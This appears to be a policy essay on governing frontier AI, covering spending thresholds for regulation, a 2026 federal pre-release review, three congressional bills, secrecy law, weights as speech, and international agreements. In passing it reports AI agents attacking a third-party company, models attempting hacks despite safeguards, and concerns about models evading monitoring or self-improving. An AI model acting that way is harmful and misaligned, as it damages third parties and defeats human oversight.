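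Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which could make models less safe. Anthropic would instead look at what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI is contributing to the development of its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the laboratory's internal processes. These criteria are much better than the number of training operations, but they are hard to assess before training starts, when a developer needs to know whether a law will apply.

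### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by regulating companies instead of models. In their sample wording, a company is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. An accountant can check the first figure without settling what counts as a training operation. The threshold excludes startups, and a company can't avoid regulation by training a smaller model.

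They also point out that if a law applied only once a developer had found that its model was dangerous, the developer would have a good reason not to look. If the law applied based on spending instead, the developer could not avoid it by staying ignorant.

They also argue that several models can create risks together. A laboratory might have a highly capable agent with no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has such information. Either might be fairly safe alone. Under rules that cover models one at a time, regulators could miss what happens when the agent queries the weaker model, but an inspector of the whole company might notice.

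The heaviest duties in the state laws already depend on revenue as well as compute. A company must meet both tests, so the revenue test only reduces the number of companies covered. It excludes a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing, which a spending test would cover.

A law based on spending would also have a gap, because it would not cover a rival that learned to build a comparable model for $300 million. I think the best answer is to cover a company if it spends heavily or if its models pass a set level of ability in tests. That would bring back some of the arguments over measurement, but only for the few laboratories that spend less and still have very capable models.

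### A voluntary review in Washington

The federal government has no comparable safety law. Its main measure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

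A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since this limited release comes first.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could fail if major developers stay out, if the definition is too narrow or if the review is too short to find problems. The order is also mainly about cybersecurity, so it might never cover a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological virus. The order does not require developers that take part to fix what the reviewers find.

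Under section 3(c), the order's provisions on frontier models do not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is weaker than a ban, because another section preserves the powers officials have under other laws. Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later.

The voluntary approach has since become stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. They also compare the administration's current approach to a system in which models need approval before release. If they are right, laboratories already face something like licensing, without a statute that sets the standard or gives them a way to appeal.

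### Three bills and the fight over state law

Congress could replace the state laws with a single federal statute that overrides, or preempts, them, but a president can't preempt state law merely by signing an order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

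Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, tried a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first draft in June 2026. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which proposed uniform national standards for audits and incident reports to avoid what its sponsors called a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

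The attack on Hugging Face weakened the case for that trade. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and insisted that states keep the right to go further. By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two stronger proposals had appeared. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim and colleagues explain how the three proposals differ.

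| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |

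The MONITOR Act comes closest to a nuclear operating licence. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, proposes evaluators somewhat like the inspectors who work at each nuclear plant. They would test models before the company used them internally and again before customers got them, so they might catch problems that a review of finished products would miss. They would also depend less on the laboratories than private verifiers could if the laboratories chose and paid those verifiers. Hiring enough good evaluators on government salaries would be difficult.

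The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would help a victim like Hugging Face. It is the only one of the three that directly addresses AI improving itself. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require a company to limit how fast its models' abilities grow, or the resources that go into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let the center ban fully automated AI research.

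Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three bills, and Trump would have to sign whatever passed. Another problem for the SAFE AI Act is that most of its provisions would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it on January 3, 2027, the day the new Congress meets, they would take effect in July 2028. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill was signed, but until July 2028 would have to decide when to use them without most of the testing system the bill is meant to create.

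## Secrecy, publication and foreign researchers

If government evaluators worked inside AI laboratories, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, they would see test results that the public might never see. Several American laws can make technical information secret, but none covers ordinary AI research that a company pays for itself and doesn't try to patent. Congress could extend these laws within the limits set by the First Amendment.

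### What officials can classify

The Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009) reprints Executive Order 13526, which sets rules for marking information "Confidential", "Secret" or "Top Secret". Officials may classify only information that the US government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. They must also be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. The order defines control as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. An export-licence requirement therefore doesn't bring a private laboratory's research under government control.

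These rules cover the results of the National Security Agency's own tests and a model that a contractor trains on secret intelligence, but not a better training method that a laboratory discovers with its own money, however dangerous officials think it is. If the government bought 5% of OpenAI, that wouldn't change, because a shareholder doesn't own a company's research. Taking over the whole laboratory probably would change it, so nationalization could make far more AI research secret than adding models to the Munitions List.

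The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", but this protects AI research only weakly, because officials routinely link such research to national security. If officials seriously doubt that information needs to be classified, they must leave it unclassified, though the order gives nobody a right to enforce that rule in court.

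### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act covers much more private work, but only on nuclear subjects. Its category of "restricted data" includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted without anyone having to classify it first, even if a private citizen worked it out alone.

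Suppose someone gets a chatbot to combine published physics papers into a workable bomb design. On a plain reading of the Act, the answer could be restricted data as soon as the model writes it. The company running the chatbot would probably not have committed a crime, because the Act's main penalties for disclosure require intent to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or at least reason to believe the data will be used that way. A company that knew its model gave such answers and kept the model online would have a weaker defense.

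*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, and concludes that Congress would have to pass a new statute to do it. It would be hard to define which research to classify, because much of the mathematics behind a frontier model is also useful for building a spam filter, whereas very few people outside weapons programmes need to know how to compress plutonium.

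### Secret patents

A patent application must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office sends sensitive applications to agencies such as the Navy or the Energy Department. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* notes that these orders can apply even when a private person or company owns the invention outright and has received no government support.

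The talk *Your patent sucks* puts the latest count of secrecy orders in force at 6,543, and the number imposed on private inventors in fiscal 2025 at 18. The Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* end a year earlier, with 6,471 orders in force. New orders rose from 125 in fiscal 2023 to 356 in fiscal 2024, but none of the 2024 orders applied to a private inventor. Of the 356, 145 were of the mildest type, which a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes as controlling disclosures that would break export law. Another 94 required the inventor to treat the application like other classified material.

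An order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that inventors can appeal but may not know why officials chose their application, because the list of sensitive subjects is classified. The 1971 list, which is public, included solar generators and inflatable boats. Inventors can also seek compensation, though in 1980 a congressional committee called this right "more illusory than real".

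An AI laboratory can avoid a secrecy order by not applying for a patent. Researchers who want a patent can often publish first, because American law gives them a year after publication to apply. A secrecy order would then come too late to keep the work secret. The Act is therefore a minor threat to open AI research.

### Bomb designs and encryption code

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article. The judge thought that publishing such destructive information could threaten people's lives, and with them their freedom of speech. About six months later, a local newspaper printed a letter containing similar information,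 and the government dropped the case.

*United States v. Progressive* is the only case in which a court has directly considered born secrets, according to Mark and Scher. No appeals court ruled on the case, so it doesn't bind other judges. It also showed that a court order can achieve little when other people can work out the same secret.

Courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are government orders that block publication in advance. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard that has become the usual test.

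Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to have trouble passing that test without hard evidence. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated such destruction by AI. The government has better evidence now, because OpenAI's agents have attacked a real company and OpenAI's models have broken into a hardened test network. But that evidence is about finished models. A paper describing a better training method does no damage until someone with thousands of chips spends weeks or months using it, so the damage is hardly immediate. The government would have a better case for banning a paper that listed unrepaired flaws in hospital software.

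The encryption cases are closer to AI. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence to publish it. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules and the rehearing never took place.

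In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The court added that judges weighing the government's reasons for restricting code should also consider what the code can do. The decision is still good law in the circuit's four states.

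### Are model weights speech?

Mark and Scher apply these cases to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms in a form that other engineers can read and discuss. Weights instruct a machine, much like the object code that computers run. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit did not decide whether object code is protected, because Snuffle did not involve any. Mark and Scher incorrectly say that the court refused to protect it.

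Model weights could count as protected speech even though people can't read them. Nobody can read the numbers in a digital music file, yet a ban on sharing protest songs as MP3s would plainly restrict speech. The better argument against protecting weights is that they carry no fixed message, whereas a song file carries a particular message from a musician to a listener. An open-weight developer could reply that it publishes weights partly so that other researchers can study them, and some judges might accept that.

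Convincing a court that model weights are speech might not help the developer much. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did. A Texas judge used similar reasoning in 2015 when he refused to stop the State Department from restricting online files for 3D-printed guns. The government could therefore probably restrict the release of dangerous weights, but it would probably lose if it tried to ban most research papers.

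Mark and Scher explain that a licensing system that restricts speech needs clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and that the government must justify each refusal. Munitions law does not fit these requirements well because Congress has barred courts from reviewing which items go on the munitions list. A new licensing statute for AI could meet all of them.

### What each category makes public

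Laws also differ in what they require companies to disclose.

| Legal treatment | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Munition | Very little about the design | Controlled technical data |
| Public utility | Accounts, prices and much of the evidence in price cases | Plans that would help an attacker, and some trade secrets |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports and details the developer may redact |
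| Federal voluntary review | General descriptions | The test, the framework and the names of trusted partners |

Regulating AI laboratories as utilities would reveal information they now guard closely. Large American electricity companies file yearly accounts that anyone can download. If a commission set a laboratory's prices and required similar accounts, competitors could learn what the laboratory had paid for chips and how long it expected them to last. The public would learn much less about whether the laboratory's models were safe, because the commission would be examining its costs.

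California's AI safety law lets developers remove details from their safety reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and why. If the State Department classified a model as a weapon by putting it on the Munitions List, the developer could use the national-security exception to withhold a large part of that model's report, which could weaken the California law without overriding it.

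### Stolen models and unseen mistakes

The best argument for secrecy is that nobody can recall weights after a thief copies them. Publishing research findings can also be dangerous. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had made a similar measurement but got it wrong, so they turned to heavy water and could never get enough of it. Mark and Scher cite a history of classification that suggests the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had known the American result.

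The same story is also a warning about secrecy in AI safety. Nobody corrected the Germans' mistake, which helped the Allies. But if a laboratory wrongly believes its method for monitoring AI agents works, everyone is safer if an outsider can find the error. This is true even of a rival's laboratory, because a badly controlled model could harm people far beyond the rival's own country.

Secrecy also slows research. The economist Daniel Gross studied more than 11,000 patent applications that the American government ordered kept secret during the Second World War. He found that the orders kept sensitive technology out of public view but reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. That may be an advantage for people who want AI to advance more slowly, but an order covering all frontier research would also slow work on safety.

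Government secrets can still leak or be stolen. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, posted top-secret assessments of the war in Ukraine in online chat rooms. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in federal computer systems could make those systems a target. One breach might then expose several companies' secrets.

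Secrecy classification would also change what an employee can do about a dangerous decision. Someone at a private laboratory who learns that managers have hidden a failed safety test can tell California's attorney general, or can tell a newspaper and risk a lawsuit. If the result is classified, giving it to a newspaper can be a crime. The employee would have to use official channels, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, and the public might never find out.

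A sensible rule would keep model weights and the details of unfixed flaws secret but require developers to publish what they tested, how the model performed and what went wrong. Some results would be hard to classify as secret or public. For example, publishing a finding that a model can help make a virus would warn the public, but terrorists could use it to choose which model to steal.

### Laboratories with foreign staff

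Secrecy laws also limit who can work on a model. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those from abroad will have since become permanent residents or citizens, so these figures overstate how many people nationality rules would exclude.

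The effect on each employee depends on which rules apply.

| Employee | Dual-use controls (EAR) | Munitions controls (ITAR) | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
| American citizen born in China | No licence needed | No licence needed | Possible with a clearance |
| Indian citizen with a green card | No licence needed | No licence needed | Normally excluded |
| Canadian on a work visa who was once a Chinese citizen | Counts as Canadian | Counts as Chinese as well as Canadian | Normally excluded |

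Classification is the harshest of these because a security clearance normally requires American citizenship. Even citizens can wait months for one, and those with close family abroad may wait longer or be refused.

A laboratory couldn't avoid the problem by hiring only citizens. Federal law generally forbids employers from rejecting refugees and most green-card holders because they aren't citizens, unless another law requires citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that it had discriminated against non-citizens in its export-control checks.

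The laboratory could instead keep the controlled model on separate computers and give foreign staff smaller models. An app designer might find that tolerable, but it would be much worse for a safety researcher, because the newest model is usually the one that most needs study. Commerce's June 2026 order created this problem for two weeks, until a second letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again.

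Excluding researchers can also send their knowledge abroad, because they still remember how a model was trained after they lose their jobs. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a communist. The United States held him for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the country's missile programme. One case doesn't show that nationality rules usually backfire, and some foreign employees do steal secrets.

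### Contesting a secret test

Secrecy can affect a developer even when its own work is unclassified. Under the White House order of June 2026 on frontier models, the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are "covered frontier models", and officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Suppose a start-up thinks the agency was wrong to find its model covered, perhaps because the testers gave the model a hint that no real attacker would have. Without staff who hold security clearances, the start-up may be unable to see the test questions, and so unable to show that the test was unfair. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court.

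The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. The paper recommends that independent research centres which already do secret work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the test, with officials still making the final decision. Outside assessment would probably improve the test, but it wouldn't give the start-up a right of appeal.

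The framework that governs the review is secret too. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued on September 1 to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of the withheld records. They are the seven-page framework itself, a draft executive order that the government cites as its record on legal authority, and 28 messages telling AI laboratories which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The government said that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, and that the partners' names came from confidential customer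 lists.

Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies have at least read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out. A small developer may therefore have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing what it would be agreeing to.

The scheme is officially voluntary, so the developer's simplest response is to stay out. Its voluntary status also makes it hard to sue, because a judge may find that a label with no legal consequences has not harmed anyone. If officials blocked a release because of the label, the developer would have a much better case. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence before the president made it give up wind farms near a Navy site. That right would help an AI developer less if almost all the evidence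 came from a classified test.

The government has a good reason to hide the test questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail. It has much less reason to hide the legal basis for the review or the procedure for challenging a result. Experts with clearances could rerun a disputed test without revealing it to anyone else. Executive Order 13526 already lets people with authorised access to classified information challenge its classification and appeal to an interagency panel. That panel can decide only whether a test result should be secret, so it could not correct a wrong result.

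## Effects on allies, rivals and international agreements

Foreign governments have little say over American AI decisions. When two Anthropic models went offline in June 2026, businesses and public agencies in allied countries lost access too, and their governments had no formal way to object. International agreements could give them one, but the kind of agreement depends on how AI is classified. Arms-control treaties, some with inspectors, cover weapons, shared control lists cover dual-use items, and technical standards and trade law cover utilities and general-purpose technologies.

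### Nuclear inspectors and AI

Gibbons notes that proposals for governing AI often borrow from nuclear arms control. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 may keep their weapons but must pursue disarmament talks. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and in return have a right to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

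The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the members without nuclear weapons keep their promise. Each declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. They aim to detect the loss of about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and many countries have since let the agency look for undeclared sites as well.

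Inspectors could count AI chips in a similar way. Suppose a treaty required countries to declare any training run above 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H200 running at 40% of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 100,000 of them would take about a month. A site that large needs well over 100 megawatts of power and would be hard to hide. But 10,000 chips in a much less conspicuous building could finish the same run in under ten months. Better algorithms would also weaken this threshold, as they would any compute threshold.

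Counting chips would also fail to detect a stolen model. Unlike plutonium, model weights can be copied, and those of Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, would fit on a single large hard drive.

A bigger problem with the nuclear precedent is that the five recognised nuclear powers don't have to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. An AI treaty that copied this arrangement would require inspections in countries such as Norway but exempt the leading American and Chinese laboratories, which are the ones most worth inspecting.

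### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The newest arms-control talks on AI cover only weapons that can select and attack targets without a person's approval. On November 21, 2026, the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years working on an instrument for such weapons. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that most members wanted a legally binding agreement, while the United States and Russia were reluctant. Decisions need every member's consent, and some objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The conference president expects the talks to work out which weapons the law of war already forbids and which ones countries could regulate.

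Campaigners called the result of the talks watered down. Even a strong agreement would have little effect on a company that sells a chatbot, because the talks concern weapons, not the general-purpose models that someone might build into them. Compliance would also be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly turn the first into the second.

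### The Wassenaar list and its European rival

Western countries coordinated their technology controls against the Soviet bloc through a committee called COCOM, in which any member could veto another's exports. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996. Its 42 members include the United States, most of the EU, Japan, India and Russia, but not China. They maintain a list of munitions and a list of dual-use items. Neither list legally binds a member until that member writes it into its own law, and each member decides for itself whether to grant an export licence.

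The members change the lists only by consensus. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used this rule to block many new entries. Adding frontier models would therefore need Russia's agreement, even though the controls might be meant to restrict Russia.

Other members have started to work around Russia. The EU has its own dual-use list, which binds all 27 member states, although national officials still issue the licences. The list normally follows those of Wassenaar and similar groups. In September 2025 the European Commission added items that Russia's veto had kept off the shared list, including quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment. The United States, Britain and Japan have adopted similar controls. Acting separately is quicker than waiting for consensus, but exporters have to deal with lists that no longer quite match.

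Wassenaar's members have already tried to control hacking tools. In 2013 they added to their export control list software designed to create or operate "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences. When the Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply these controls in the United States in 2015, security researchers protested that they could need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a flaw. In 2017 the members added exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the American rule took effect only in 2022.

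That entry covers software "specially designed" for intrusion, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. The lists also exempt software and technology in the public domain, which would exclude most open-weight models. Members could write a new entry based on what a model can do, but the intrusion-software rule took nine years to become American law after members agreed to it.

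### Standards and trade rules

Utilities have long needed international rules. Twenty European countries founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 so that clerks would not have to copy telegrams by hand at each border. Its successor, a UN agency, still coordinates radio frequencies and telephone standards.

AI has international standards too. In 2023 two standards bodies, ISO and IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they follow it. American and Chinese engineers work on the same standards committee without their governments having to agree on whether AI is a weapon. But these standards often take about three years to write, and they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. A company can also follow good management procedures and still build a dangerous model.

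Trade law is binding, but it does little to help foreign users of American models. Using a model from abroad counts as a service under the World Trade Organization's General Agreement on Trade in Services. The agreement mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell into a country. It gives customers much less protection when their supplier's own government stops the sale, so Denmark would have had a weak case against the June order.

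The rules for goods are stricter because they forbid most export restrictions other than taxes. China cited them in December 2022 when it complained to the World Trade Organization about American chip controls. The United States replied that the organization should not judge security measures, and the complaint has not led to a ruling.

Both agreements have a security exception that lets a country take action it "considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges can check whether such an emergency exists. The United States rejects that view. It has also blocked appointments to the organisation's appeals body since before 2019, so a country that loses a case can appeal to a body with no judges and leave the dispute unresolved.

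Calling a model a weapon might help Washington defend a ban on shipping computers with the model installed, because the WTO security exception for goods expressly covers trade in arms. It would add little to the defence of a ban on remote access, which is how nearly all foreign customers use American models. The exception for services has no arms clause and instead covers services that supply a military establishment.

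A utility label could help foreign businesses more. An annex to the services agreement requires countries to give foreign suppliers access to public telephone and data networks on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms, so they can provide services the country has opened to foreigners. A similar annex for AI could entitle a Canadian software company to build its American product on an American model. The security exception would still apply, but a government that had promised access would have to invoke it to refuse.

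### How allies reacted to the June order

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argued that the order had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. She noted that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, so Britain lost access to a model it had helped to test.

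The risk extends beyond Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the American government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

They compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, China and Russia each paid for a separate system (Galileo, BeiDou and GLONASS), and together they spent tens of billions of dollars. Europe did so even though it had been allied with the United States for decades and had never been cut off from GPS. With AI, allies did lose access, in June 2026, so they have a stronger reason to look for alternatives.

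Many national AI programmes predate the order, however, so it can't have caused them. India approved one worth about $1.2 billion in 2024. In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for up to five very large computing sites, and that August South Korea chose five teams to develop Korean models. The order probably strengthened the case for these programmes, but governments also want local jobs, companies and models that work well in their own languages.

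Most countries may also be unable to build a model as good as the leaders'. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a country needs three years to match today's best model, the best model by then would cost 8 to 43 times as much. Anthropic recently disclosed that most of its 2026 models needed fairly modest amounts of training compute, which suggests that the true figure may be lower. If so, a newcomer would need less money but would still have to learn the better methods, which laboratories keep secret.

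Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend a mixture of cheaper measures, including negotiating guaranteed access in advance, sharing computing with neighbouring countries, and running models on domestic computers. Running models domestically would protect a country best. If Norway had a copy of a model's weights in its own data centre, the US government could forbid updates but could not switch the model off remotely. However, American officials would have good reason to examine the transfer of those weights closely, because it would probably count as an export.

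### The Chinese alternative

Open-weight models are the obvious choice for a government that wants weights it can keep, and the leading ones are Chinese. One of them, Kimi K3, cannot yet fully replace the best American models. In the joint British and American tests that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, it completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 flaws in browser software, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so on about 20.

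Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. An export order meant to keep hacking tools from people who would misuse them could therefore lead allies to adopt a somewhat weaker model that is more likely to attempt hacking. This is a drawback of the controls, though it might not matter to a government that only wants to check its own software for flaws.

China could also restrict its models, and Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might if, for example, someone used one to attack Chinese interests. Beijing can't recall weights already downloaded, so a ministry in Brazil could keep using its copy of Kimi K3. But the ministry might not get the next version, and its old copy would become a poor defence against attackers with newer models. Chinese open weights are thus harder to take away than remote access to American models, but a country using them would still depend on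 China for new versions.

### Restrictions as part of a bargain

Export controls can also help build a safety regime. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly using technology that Canada and the United States had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 its members agreed to require buyers of major nuclear equipment, other than the recognised nuclear powers, to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. This gave countries that wanted a reactor a practical reason to let inspectors in.

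Suppliers of AI chips could set a similar condition. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands together control most of the supply chain for advanced chips. They could agree to sell large quantities only to countries whose laboratories accept outside testing and report serious incidents. Buyers would get a dependable supply, and the controls would reward safety instead of simply denying technology to rivals.

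The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had some features of such a bargain. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that it gave 18 close allies preferred access, nearly shut out countries under arms embargoes, and limited how much computing power all other countries could import. Governments in this middle group could raise their limits by adopting American-style security and export rules. But the group included allies, such as NATO member Poland, and some of these allies objected strongly. The rule never took full effect, so nobody knows whether the incentive would have worked.

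The June order had no published criteria and, at first, no exceptions for allies. A French company could not have kept its access by improving its security, because the order did not specify what level of security was sufficient. Controls can support a joint regime only if other governments help write the conditions and can rely on access once they meet them.

Chip suppliers would also be open to political pressure for exceptions, as the nuclear suppliers were. In 2008 the nuclear suppliers exempted India from their inspection rule at Washington's request, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would have less reason than most buyers to accept the chip suppliers' terms, because it makes a growing share of its own chips.

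### The Paris Call

In late 2026, several governments tried to agree on safety without first settling what kind of technology AI is. In September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Paris Call followed on November 9, at a meeting Macron hosted.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026, full text at Government.nl) commits signatories to developing a common way to evaluate frontier models and to publishing the results that are not sensitive. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. This is more than California's law requires, and it addresses the kind of failure behind the July attack on Hugging Face. Developers also promise to support independent evaluation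 "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse.

Governments and companies also promised to share information about serious incidents, but agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for doing so would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and reported that the French safety group CeSIA criticized it as too weak.

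The first list had six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's version, published the next day, has nine countries, with Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone added. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that by November 23 Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta were not on the original list, though the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

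Macron has suggested making acceptance of the principles a condition for selling AI in a country's market. That would give the declaration some force, but it could start a trade dispute. A European rule requiring Google to endorse a particular declaration would be much harder to defend than one requiring every company to submit its models for testing, which would be fairly easy to justify as a safety measure.

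### Washington and Beijing

A safety agreement will mean little without the United States and China, which produce nearly all frontier models. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

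Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

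The safety channel may prove more useful than the military promise. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 agreed to warn each other about certain nuclear accidents. Neither had to reveal how its weapons worked. Similarly, if an American laboratory lost control of hundreds of AI agents and they attacked a Chinese network, the US government could warn Beijing that the attack was an accident. Chinese officials would have to believe the warning, which is a good reason to start using the channel for small incidents before a large one occurs.

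### The UN proposal

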